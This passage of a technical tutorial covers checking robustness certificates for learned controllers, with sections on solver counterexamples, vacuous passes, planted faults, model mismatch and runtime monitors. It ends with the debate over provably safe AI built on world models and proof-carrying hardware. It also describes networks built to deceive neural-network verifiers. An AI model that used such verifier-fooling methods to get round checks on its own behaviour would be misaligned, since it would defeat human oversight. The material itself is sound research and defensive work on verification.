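The solvers described so far return a proof, a suspected counterexample, or no result within the time limit. For a robust condition, the counterexample is a state x paired with a value p of the uncertain quantities. In the scalar example, it is the three numbers x, a and w. The pair shows where V fails to decrease and for which plant, so it often suggests the right repair. But a solver with a tolerance δ can also report a pair at which the condition holds, so the engineer should check the pair before changing anything.

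### Examining a reported pair

Cao and colleagues recheck each counterexample independently before their system acts on it. An engineer can do the same in four steps:

1. Check that the pair satisfies every bound in the original query. If it doesn't, it is not a counterexample.
2. Evaluate the exact condition at the pair, in fractions or interval arithmetic. If the condition holds there, search nearby for a point where it fails. If there is none, lower δ or split the region, and run the query again.
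3. If the condition fails, ask whether the uncertainty value is physically possible. If it is not, add the missing relation to the query.
4. If the value is possible, the certificate is wrong for the stated claim. Simulate the plant from that state to find out whether a different certificate could help.

With δ = 0.001, the scalar query on 0.13 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.82 can produce two kinds of false alarm. First, the solver may report x = 0.127, a = 0.8 and w = 0.1. V' is positive there, but the state lies just inside the excluded neighbourhood, and the δ-weakening loosens that neighbourhood's edge. Second, the solver may report x = 0.13 with the same a and w, where the condition holds by a narrow margin. Both false alarms disappear with δ = 10⁻⁶. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues avoids the first kind because it counts a box as evidence of failure only if the whole box lies outside the excluded neighbourhood.

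Barrier queries contain the equation B(x) = 0, which a floating-point state rarely satisfies exactly. The engineer can instead take two nearby states at which B has opposite signs and use interval arithmetic to confirm that B' > 0 on the whole segment between them. Because B is continuous, it equals zero somewhere on that segment, and the state where it does violates the condition.

For nonlinear systems, Ren and colleagues first run an optimiser on each linear piece of the barrier to look for real violations, and call dReal only if it finds none. For their one linear system, they use linear programs. Together, these methods settled all 24 barriers they tested, showing that 17 were valid and 7 were not.

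The third step matters for the earlier pendulum if the query treats its two coefficients as independent variables, because the solver may then return a pair of values that no real pendulum has. If it does, the query should use l and m as variables, and the certificate may be fine as it is.

A possible pair disproves the certificate, but the plant may still be stable. Take the earlier system dx/dt = −0.1x + p·y, dy/dt = −(11 − p)·x − 0.1y with the candidate V = x² + y². At x = 1, y = −1 and p = 1, V' is +17.6, but a certificate that depends on p proves that the system settles for every constant p. By contrast, suppose the engineer extends the scalar query to |x| ≤ 0.9 and the solver returns x = 0.88, a = 0.82 and w = 0.05. V' is +0.0087, and a simulation shows the state moving outwards and never returning, so no certificate can prove that this plant settles from 0.88.

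A timeout leaves no pair to examine, and a longer time limit seldom helps. When Cao and colleagues ran SMT solvers alone on their 81 verified certificates, the solvers proved 58 with a limit of 30 seconds per inequality and 59 with a limit of 900 seconds. It is usually better to eliminate a variable, split the region by hand or switch to a solver with tighter bounds. An "unknown" from α,β-CROWN is slightly more informative, because it also means that the program searched for violations and found none. Li and colleagues describe how it searches by gradient steps before it computes any bounds, and again on the smaller boxes.

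### Repairs and what they cost

The table ranks the repairs by how much finished work they undo, starting with the least.

| Repair | Violations it suits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the region | near the outer edge | some starting states |
| Enlarge the residual set | near the equilibrium | accuracy of the final position |
| Tighten the uncertainty set with evidence | at values that new measurements rule out | plants and conditions outside the new set |
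| Retrain V on worst-case pairs | where V rises but the plant still settles | the old certificate, and possibly some verified area |
| Change the controller | where the plant itself escapes | every earlier proof about the controlled system |

Shrinking the region to |x| ≤ 0.82 removes the violation at 0.88. If the plant has to recover from 0.85, though, the engineer needs a different repair from further down the table. If new measurements show that |w| never exceeds 0.05, V decreases for |x| between about 0.063 and 0.861, which covers 0.85. Without such evidence, extra feedback of −0.5x makes V decrease for |x| from about 0.077 to 0.9. The actuator must then deliver up to 0.45, and the uncertainty model must include the actuator's error.

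Retraining has to include the uncertainty value p. At x = 0.88 the nominal V' is −0.175, so a training loss that uses the nominal dynamics does not penalize that state. For each state, the engineer should compute the worst p, from the corners or the dual-norm formula, and train on the pair (x, p). A single pair is too little to change a network reliably. Edwards and colleagues add a random cloud of points around each counterexample and follow the gradient towards the worst violation. The same method works in the joint space of x and p if the points stay within their bounds.

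Li and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting network and can produce a model that is hard to verify. Their alternative, certified training, divides the domain into boxes and uses the verifier's bound on each box as the training objective. For a planar quadrotor, it produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

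### Shrinking the set until the check passes

Shrinking the uncertainty set until the check passes adds almost nothing to the nominal result, because a strict nominal pass on a closed, bounded region still holds under a small enough uncertainty set, as noted earlier for barriers. In the scalar example, raising the lower limit of a from 0.8 to 0.93 makes the check pass up to |x| = 0.9. But if the real plant has a = 0.85, a disturbance of 0.1 still pushes the state outwards from 0.9.

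The engineer should change a bound only for a reason that would have justified the change even if the first check had passed, such as a better measurement or a tighter manufacturing tolerance, and should record that reason before rerunning the solver. The solver cannot determine whether the set is wide enough for the real plant.

Cao and colleagues apply a similar rule to their system. After a counterexample to stability, the system must change the certificate or the controller and may not restrict the domain. For a region of attraction, it may change the level of V, but the sublevel set must still contain all the required starting states. The researchers also rechecked 19 certificates that existing tools had accepted under the tools' own conditions, some of which excluded a neighbourhood of the origin or allowed a δ tolerance. Under the original conditions, only 11 passed, while four ended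 in δ-sat and four failed.

### Finding the largest tolerable disturbance

Instead of asking only whether a certificate tolerates the stated w̄, the engineer can look for the largest w̄ it tolerates. Take the boundary check for |x| ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.5 the worst outward velocity is 0.125 − 0.8·0.5 + w̄, so the check passes for every w̄ below

0.8·0.5 − 0.125 = 0.275.

When no such formula is available, bisection finds the number:

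1. Start with a value that passes and a value that fails, here 0 and 0.5.
2. Check the value halfway between them.
3. If it passes, it replaces the lower value. Otherwise it replaces the upper one.
4. Stop when the two values are close enough, and report the lower one.

The first check, at 0.25, passes, and the next, at 0.375, fails. After nine checks, the limit lies between 0.2744 and 0.2754. The search works because a larger disturbance set contains every smaller one, so a pass at one value implies a pass at all lower values as long as the certificate, controller and region stay fixed. Counting a timeout as a failure keeps the lower value proved, but the certificate may still hold at the upper value. Wang, Wu and Singh used this kind of search for the robustness bounds reported earlier.

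A bounding tool can sometimes find the limit in one run. In this example, the limit is the smallest value of a·|x| − |x|³ over the boundary and the allowed values of a. α,β-CROWN has a mode that minimises such an expression, but it reports the best value it has found, and the true minimum may be lower. A separate mode returns a proved lower bound.

The figure 0.275 is more useful than a single pass at 0.1. It shows that the disturbance could grow to 2.7 times its stated limit before this proof fails. If a later measurement raises w̄ to 0.15, nobody needs to rerun the check. The figure also makes it possible to compare designs, including different safe sets for the same plant:

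| Safe set | Largest tolerable w̄ |
|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.2 | 0.152 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.3 | 0.213 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | 0.275 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.7 | 0.217 |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.8 | 0.128 |

A smaller set can be harder to verify. With w̄ = 0.2, the check passes for |x| ≤ 0.5 but fails for |x| ≤ 0.2, where the pull towards the origin is too weak to hold the state inside.

The figure applies only to the condition the solver checked. At w̄ = 0.27 the check still proves safety, since the state cannot leave |x| ≤ 0.5. It proves almost nothing about settling, because V decreases only for |x| above about 0.456.

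### Passes that prove less than they seem to

An "unsat" answer deserves as much scrutiny as a counterexample, because the solver proves only the formula it is given. Even a deliberate tolerance changes what a pass means. One example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks whether V(next state) < 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so a pass guarantees decrease only where V(x) is above 10⁻⁵.

**Contradictory bounds.** Suppose an engineer checks a pendulum for |θ| ≤ 0.5 radians and wants to exclude angles within 3 degrees of the equilibrium, but types |θ| ≥ 3. No angle satisfies both bounds. The usual symptom is an immediate "unsat" answer that stays the same when V changes.

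Specialists call such a pass vacuous. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely test for it. Deleting the assertion about V', as described earlier, reveals the contradiction but not its source. To find the source in program code, *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015) inserts an always-failing statement after each assumption and checks whether any execution can reach it. For a solver query, the engineer can add the bounds one at a time and check after each that a solution still exists.

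A range can also be too narrow without being empty. If someone types 1.2 for both limits of a, the query has solutions but covers only one plant. Substituting each intended extreme, such as a = 0.8, into the bounds exposes this mistake.

A check can pass wrongly because of a norm mismatch between the query and the measured disturbance bound. Consider dx/dt = −x + d₁, dy/dt = −y + d₂ with V = (x² + y²)/2, where measurements limit each disturbance component to 0.1. At distance 0.12 from the origin, a query over the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 passes, since V' is at most −0.0024. The condition fails over the box, since V' is +0.0026 when x = y > 0 and both components are 0.1. The mismatch can be detected by evaluating the condition at the corners of the box, or by enlarging the radius by √n for n components.

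**An error bound from a smaller region.** As in the spring example, this mistake doesn't show in the solver's answer. The warning sign is a checked region that extends past the data. Comparing areas can't rule this out. For example, the set x² + 4y² ≤ 1 has less than half the area of the box |x| ≤ 0.9, |y| ≤ 0.9, but its tips reach |x| = 1, outside the box. A separate query should search for a state in the checked set but outside the region where ε is valid, and it should return "unsat". If the model also takes the control command as an input, the query must also cover the command's range.

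**A disturbance that carries the state out of the box.** In discrete time, V can fall while the state jumps to a place that nobody checked. For V = x²/(1 + x⁴), a step from 0.9 to 3 lowers V from 0.49 to 0.11. The symptom is a simulated trajectory that leaves the box although V falls at every step. Li and colleagues therefore require the next state to lie in the box for every allowed w, as well as a condition on V:

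V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can add. If ψ(w) is at most κ·c, a state with V(x) ≤ c has a next state with V at most (1 − κ)·c + κ·c = c, so the trajectory stays in the sublevel set. The test is a query for a state in this set and an allowed w that lead outside the box. In continuous time, the earlier check that the velocity does not point out of the box has to cover every allowed disturbance.

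**The plant's controller may differ from the query's.** Suppose the query contains the feedback −0.5x, but the actuator cannot deliver more than 0.1 in magnitude. At x = 0.9, with a = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the velocity is −0.341 in the query and +0.009 in the plant. With this kind of mismatch, the commands in the plant's log typically differ from the query's formula at the same state. The engineer should compare the two controllers at many states, including those where the actuator reaches its limits.

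If the difference is intentional, it needs a proved bound and must be included in the uncertainty model. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network that replaces an optimisation-based controller. The designers make the original controller robust to errors up to a prescribed size, and its guarantees also hold for the network if the network's error stays within that size along the trajectory.

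The certificate can also change after the check. For the earlier candidate V = x² + c·y² on the disc of radius 100, c = 2499.6 is valid, but truncating it to three digits gives 2490, which is not. Edwards and colleagues round the coefficients before the solver runs, so the solver checks the rounded function. Cao and colleagues store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the certificate and its conditions, and compare it before verification.

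**Unsound rounding.** Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violate properties a verifier had declared proved, because the verifier neglected rounding errors. A very small margin, or an answer that changes between single and double precision, is a reason to suspect this problem. Recomputing the bounds in interval arithmetic tests for it, with outward rounding so that each interval contains the true value. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) needed at least 163 bits of precision to follow one solution for 1,000 steps this way, because the intervals widen as the steps accumulate. A certificate check evaluates single states, so it avoids this accumulation.

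Even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, the deployed controller can still make rounding errors, which can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built malicious networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of such operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. For an ordinary controller, the engineer can bound the rounding error and treat it as an actuator error. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) prove safety for all time while accounting for finite-precision errors in sensing, actuation and computation.

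### Planting a known fault

Giving the solver a problem that must fail also tests every step from model to answer. In the scalar example, the boundary check for |x| ≤ 0.5 with w̄ = 0.3 has a real counterexample, so if the check passes, there is an error in the encoding or the solver.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) applies this idea to neural network verifiers. It contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, trained so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance of this benchmark had a counterexample, so an "unsat" answer probably meant a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) kept the benchmark and added a residual network. Running a second solver is another check. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions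 with Anchored Neural Networks* uses both dReal and α,β-CROWN. But if both solvers are given the same faulty formula, both will return the same wrong result.

### A reviewer's checklist

- Does the query have solutions without the negated condition, and do its bounds admit every intended extreme value?
- Do the norm and units of each bound match the evidence for it?
- Does the region where ε is valid contain every state and command in the check?
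- Can any allowed disturbance carry the state out of the checked set?
- Are the certificate and controller in the query identical to the final versions, including limits and rounding?
- How large is the margin compared with δ and the rounding error?
- Did any bound change after a failed run, and what evidence supports the change?
- What is the largest disturbance that passes, and does the check fail just above it?
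- Does the same setup reject a problem with a known counterexample?

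## What the guarantee covers when the plant differs from the model

A check that satisfies every point on the reviewer's list still proves only that the property holds if the plant's behaviour always lies in the uncertainty model. The solver cannot prove that the plant meets this condition, because it checks only the model.

In the scalar example, suppose the real plant has a = 0.6 and a constant push w = 0.2, both outside the model. The state's velocity is then x³ − 0.6x + 0.2. For x ≥ 0 this is smallest at x ≈ 0.447, where it equals 0.0211. A state that starts at the origin therefore moves right at a speed of at least 0.021 and must leave |x| ≤ 0.5 within 0.5/0.0211 ≈ 24 time units. A numerical solution gives an exit time of about 10.6. The state then accelerates away as the cubic term grows. This happens even though the barrier B = x² − 0.25 passed its robust check and the proof contains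 no error.

The theorem doesn't cover plants outside the set, though some of them are safe. The boundary check for |x| ≤ 0.5 passes whenever 0.5a − 0.125 is greater than w̄. Plants with a = 0.6 and w̄ = 0.1, or with a = 0.8 and w̄ = 0.2, pass this check, but a plant with a = 0.6 and w̄ = 0.2 fails it. The disturbance limit of 0.275 found earlier applies only to plants with a ≥ 0.8, and at a = 0.6 the limit drops to 0.175.

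A plant can also satisfy the premise with a parameter outside its interval, because the premise concerns velocities. For example, with a = 0.7 and w = 0, the velocity is −0.7x + x³, which equals −0.8x + x³ + 0.1x. For |x| ≤ 0.9, the term 0.1x never exceeds 0.1 in size. The plant therefore moves exactly like one with a = 0.8 and a varying disturbance of 0.1x, so the proof covers it.

Wei and colleagues (2026) note that their method does not certify stability for an unknown model, because certification over a region requires reliable knowledge of the dynamics. The method does tolerate a mismatch of known size. For example, suppose the mismatch vanishes at the equilibrium and has known Lipschitz constants K_x in the state and K_u in the command. If the controller has Lipschitz constant γ, the mismatch is at most (K_x + K_u·γ)·|x|, which can serve as the disturbance bound. The guarantee is then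 only as reliable as this bound, and Wei and colleagues treat finding the constants as a separate problem. The same holds for the proof by Zhou and colleagues, although their paper's title includes the word "unknown".

### A bound that holds with 99 percent confidence

If an engineer is 99 percent confident that a bound holds at every state and time the proof uses, they can be at least 99 percent confident in the conclusion, since it holds whenever the bound does. The proof cannot justify a higher figure, because it adds no information about the plant.

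Most proofs need several bounds at once. If separate tests each give 99 percent confidence in the interval for a, in w̄ and in ε, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3 percent, the sum of the three 1 percent chances of error. Confidence that all three hold is therefore at least 97 percent, however the failures are related. With twenty such bounds, it would be at least 80 percent. Multiplying the confidences gives a slightly higher figure but requires independence, and bounds from the same faulty sensor are not independent.

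Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) use both rules in *Neural Barriers*. Their controller learns the effect of wind on a small quadrotor during flight, and conformal prediction bounds the remaining model error. The main theorem combines error bounds at two moments, each with failure probability α/2, so the result fails with probability at most α. For separate bounds on each state variable, they instead multiply the probabilities that the bounds hold, which they note assumes independence. With six variables at 90 percent each, multiplication gives a 53 percent probability that all six bounds hold, while the sum rule gives at least 40 percent.

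The theorem of Pan and colleagues bounds the error at one moment, but the controller relies on such a bound 100 times a second. If each bound may fail with probability 10 percent, the failure probabilities add up to 100 percent after ten steps, or a tenth of a second, and the sum rule then guarantees nothing. The paper describes its guarantee as holding at all times, but 90 percent confidence in a whole flight would need a bound that covers all the steps together.

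Test runs can also share a cause of failure. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports 288 quadrotor deployments, from 12 starting points on each of 24 maps. Its table gives a 95 percent upper bound on the collision probability. According to the caption, the calculation treats the runs as independent, even though 12 runs share each map. If there were no collisions, 288 independent runs would give an upper bound of about 1.0 percent. If the map alone decided the outcome, there would be only 24 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 12 percent.

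Some certificates carry two probabilities. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) tests a controller on randomly drawn scenarios and accepts it if none violates the requirements. With the paper's settings, passing the test gives 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a violation. By the standard formula, this takes 459 samples without a violation, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. Both figures refer to the distribution from which the scenarios were drawn, so neither applies to a real plant whose scenarios follow a different distribution.

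### What an additive bound can miss

An additive bound limits the gap between true and modelled velocity at each state. Engineers often estimate it by putting the plant in a state and recording how it moves. This can miss errors that depend on the plant's history.

Suppose that the term −x in the nominal equation comes from a controller whose command arrives late by a time τ:

dx/dt = −x(t − τ) + x³.

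If the engineer holds the plant at a test state until the command has settled and then releases it, the initial velocity matches the model exactly at every state. Yet the origin is unstable for every delay above π/2 ≈ 1.57. The engineer can still bound the effect of a short delay. While |x| ≤ 0.5, the speed is at most 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the state changes by at most 0.625·τ during the delay. A delay of 0.16 therefore uses the whole disturbance bound of 0.1 and leaves no allowance for wind.

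A controller that holds its command between readings also acts on old information, as the earlier work on differential inclusions showed. An actuator adds a different complication because its output is itself a state. Let dx/dt = 0.5x + u, with the command −1.5x. If the actuator responds instantly, the result is dx/dt = −x. If u instead approaches the command with a time constant T, the origin becomes unstable for T > 2. No function of x alone can certify such a system, because u may be nonzero when x = 0. The engineer can either add u to the state or prove a bound on its distance from the command. That distance may depend on how abruptly the controller changes its command, so a bound measured with a gentle controller may fail with an aggressive one.

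An assumption that holds at first can become false as the plant wears. If a starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.01 a month, it leaves the stated interval after ten months. The barrier for |x| ≤ 0.5 remains valid for longer, because with |w| ≤ 0.1 its boundary check passes for every a above 0.45. Rechecking it with this wider interval extends the guarantee to 45 months, provided the wear stays steady.

A controller can also take the plant to states where nobody collected data. An optimiser that chooses actions with a learned model tends to favour states where the model overestimates performance. The earlier query for states and commands outside the measured region guards against this if the error bound is worst-case, but not if it holds only on average over old data.

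### Certified controllers on real hardware

Few hardware studies test a certificate against a stated uncertainty set. Most change the plant or add wind and then observe whether the controller still works, so they measure what happens when the certificate's assumptions may not hold.

Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor on a figure-eight course past two obstacles while three fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s. The controller had to keep the aircraft at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The table gives averages over five trials, with the distances measured to the obstacle surface.

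| Controller | Time with the barrier violated | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.00% | 0.13 m |
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, error proportional to position | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive, constant error | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Learned in flight, from 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learned in flight, from 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained beforehand, one stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
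| Trained beforehand, two stages | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The robust controller allows for the worst error consistent with a bound estimated in flight, and keeps its violation rate low by staying farther from the obstacles. The adaptive controllers assume a simple form for the error, which the error from the wind did not have. The learned controllers fall in between. The paper's text says the pretrained versions preserved safety, but its table shows violations in the wind for all of them. The flights also used an approximate error bound, computed from differences between noisy state estimates, because the theorem's bound made the controller too cautious in simulation. After a second stage of training on data gathered closer to the obstacles, the aircraft flew closer still and violated the barrier more often, although five trials are too few to establish a trend.

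The simulations in the same paper show that a system can stay safe even when the model error exceeds its assumed bound. Pan and colleagues set the confidence to only 60 percent, and with a single obstacle and online learning, the true error stayed within the bound 59 to 67 percent of the time. The simulated robot still never violated its barrier, because the error was rarely large in the dangerous direction when the robot had no safety margin.

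Curcio and colleagues compared their neural controllers with a linear controller whose Lyapunov function they had certified for a linear model without disturbances. The linear controller kept a pole balanced on a cart even with a strong fan blowing. On a quadrotor flying between waypoints, it was slow but succeeded without the fan. With the fan on, it failed, while the neural controllers completed the flight. Their statistical certificates did not cover the fan either, because even the more robust controller was verified only for small random errors in observations and commands. That controller's success is good evidence for the training method, but the certificate did not guarantee it.

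A premise failed more clearly at an earlier stage of the same project. The first versions of the quadrotor controllers had passed statistical verification over a small starting region in one simulator, but neither completed the course in a second, more detailed one. The statistics were sound for the first simulator, but the second behaved differently.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, worked with a humanoid that weighed 102 kg, while the model in its controller weighed 96 kg. They plan joint velocities with a simple model of the robot's geometry and treat the gap between commanded and actual velocity as a disturbance d. For a safe set h ≥ 0, the commanded velocity v must satisfy

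∇h·v ≥ −α·h + |∇h|²/k,

where a smaller k gives a larger margin. If |d| ≤ d̄, the true rate of change satisfies

h' ≥ −α·h + |∇h|²/k − |∇h|·d̄ ≥ −α·h − k·d̄²/4.

The last step completes the square. If h starts at or above zero, it may become negative, but it never falls below −k·d̄²/(4α). The guarantee therefore applies to a slightly enlarged set, and the enlargement grows with k and with the square of the disturbance bound d̄.

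An operator then steered the robot's hand towards a box. With k = 30, the hand stayed clear in all four attempts. With k = 50, it violated the barrier in all three trials, and the spheres representing the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. Lee and colleagues did not measure d̄. They followed a tuning rule that starts with small values and raises them until the robot performs well enough. The experiment supports k = 30 for the motions they tried, but without a value for d̄ the inequality gives no limit on how far the hand could intrude during a faster motion.

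### Testing the model against data

If no plant in the uncertainty model could have produced a measurement, the model is wrong. Control engineers call this test model invalidation. Barrier certificates were first used for this purpose, with a function that shows no allowed plant can get from the first measured state to the second.

The scalar example contains such a test. A state that starts in |x| ≤ 0.13 stays there for every allowed a and w, so if the sensor is accurate to 0.01, a reading above 0.14 refutes the model. The plant with a = 0.6 and w = 0.2, released at the origin, produces such a reading after about one time unit, long before it reaches 0.5.

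Velocities can reveal the error sooner, but only if the readings are far enough apart in time. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 0.001. Near the origin, the model allows a speed of about 0.1, and this plant moves at 0.2. Over 0.1 time units, the plant travels 0.019. Subtracting 0.002 for the two sensor errors leaves 0.017, still more than the 0.01 or so that the model allows. Over 0.01 time units, it travels only 0.002, and the sensor errors can hide the whole movement.

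Passing the test does not confirm the model. A plant with a = 0.6 and w = 0.05, released at the origin, settles near 0.084 and never gives a reading above 0.14. From x = 0.8 it escapes, although the certificate guarantees that every plant the model allows returns from there. Years of normal operation near the origin would not reveal the problem. The engineer has to test at the edge of the region, under the largest loads and at the end of a part's life, and still needs a physical reason to believe that nothing worse happens between the tests.

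### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor repeats the test during operation by comparing each measured movement with those the model allows, and it raises an alarm when none fits. It can catch errors that appear only after commissioning, such as those caused by wear, but only once the plant has begun to depart from the model. The plant therefore needs enough room to stop safely after the alarm.

Some runtime methods don't test the model. In *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, Feng, An and Xu (2026) update the probability of safety as observations arrive. They compute an upper bound p on the probability of seeing these observations together with a violation, and a lower bound q on the probability of the observations alone. Given the observations, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − p/q. Both bounds depend on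 dynamics and a disturbance distribution that the method takes as known. Very improbable observations may mean that the model is wrong, but here they only make q small and the safety bound weak.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate itself during operation, which avoids verifying states the system never visits. At each reading, their monitor computes a region that contains all states the system could reach in the near future, and verifies the certificate on that region. The lookahead has to cover two reading intervals, one while the check runs and another before the next result arrives, plus the time the system needs to reach safety. The monitor is sound only if the predicted region contains the future trajectory, so it also depends on a model of how fast the system can move.

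An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. The Simplex architecture, which Henzinger and colleagues mention, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified backup. In the scalar example the backup could add a feedback of −0.5x. Verify it for a wider model, with a between 0.5 and 1.3 and |w| ≤ 0.25. At x = 0.5 the worst outward velocity is

0.125 − (0.5 + 0.5)·0.5 + 0.25 = −0.125,

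so the backup keeps the state in |x| ≤ 0.5 for every plant in the wider set, including the one with a = 0.6 and w = 0.2.

The switch to the backup has to happen early enough. Suppose the readings are exact and 0.1 time units apart, and the backup needs 0.2 time units to take effect. The rule of Henzinger and colleagues then gives a lookahead of 2·0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Without the backup, no plant in the wider set moves outwards faster than 0.125 between |x| = 0.45 and |x| = 0.5, so |x| grows by at most 0.05 during the lookahead. Switching whenever a reading shows |x| ≥ 0.45 is therefore soon enough. This holds even if a and w leave their original intervals, provided they stay within the wider ones and the sensor and the switch work.

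The controller's solver can provide another warning of model mismatch. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a safety filter that may relax its constraint slightly when it cannot satisfy it exactly. The researchers trained the models with a friction of 1.0, then lowered only the plant's friction. Without the filter, the planner was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts at a friction of 0.85 and on 7 at 0.70. With the filter, it was unsafe on none at 0.85 and on 1 at 0.70. The solver relaxed the constraint in 0.16 percent of steps at a friction of 1.0, 1.4 percent at 0.85 and 1.0 percent at 0.70. A jump in this rate suggests that the model no longer fits the plant, although the rate did not rise steadily with the mismatch in this test.

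### The dispute over world models

Some AI researchers want to use the same kind of conditional proof for AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model takes the place of the uncertainty model. They argue that a proof, unlike a test, covers everything the model allows and states its assumptions so others can examine them. The model may leave quantities uncertain, so it does not have to predict the world exactly.

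Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs are about symbols, so what they establish about the physical world depends on how well the symbols match it. The match can be good for a bridge or an aircraft. But the threats that worry AI researchers most involve living organisms and human behaviour, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model these in enough detail or measure their starting conditions.

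Supporters can answer that engineers may choose what to build. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already proposed restricting AI through hardware designed to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. A proof about such a device requires a model of the device and of how someone might tamper with it, which is a much smaller task than modelling society. The proof also establishes less, because a chip can enforce its rules even if those rules don't prevent the harm.

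The two sides agree that the proof is conditional but disagree about how often anyone can justify the condition. Control engineering provides some evidence for each side. A quadrotor has a dozen state variables, well-understood physics and cheap sensors, and its designers can repeat a test flight as often as they like. Even so, wind from fans made a controller with a valid certificate fail. The engineers can measure that wind, widen the disturbance set and run the check again, but for many of the systems in Dickson's objection, nobody yet knows how to make the equivalent measurement.
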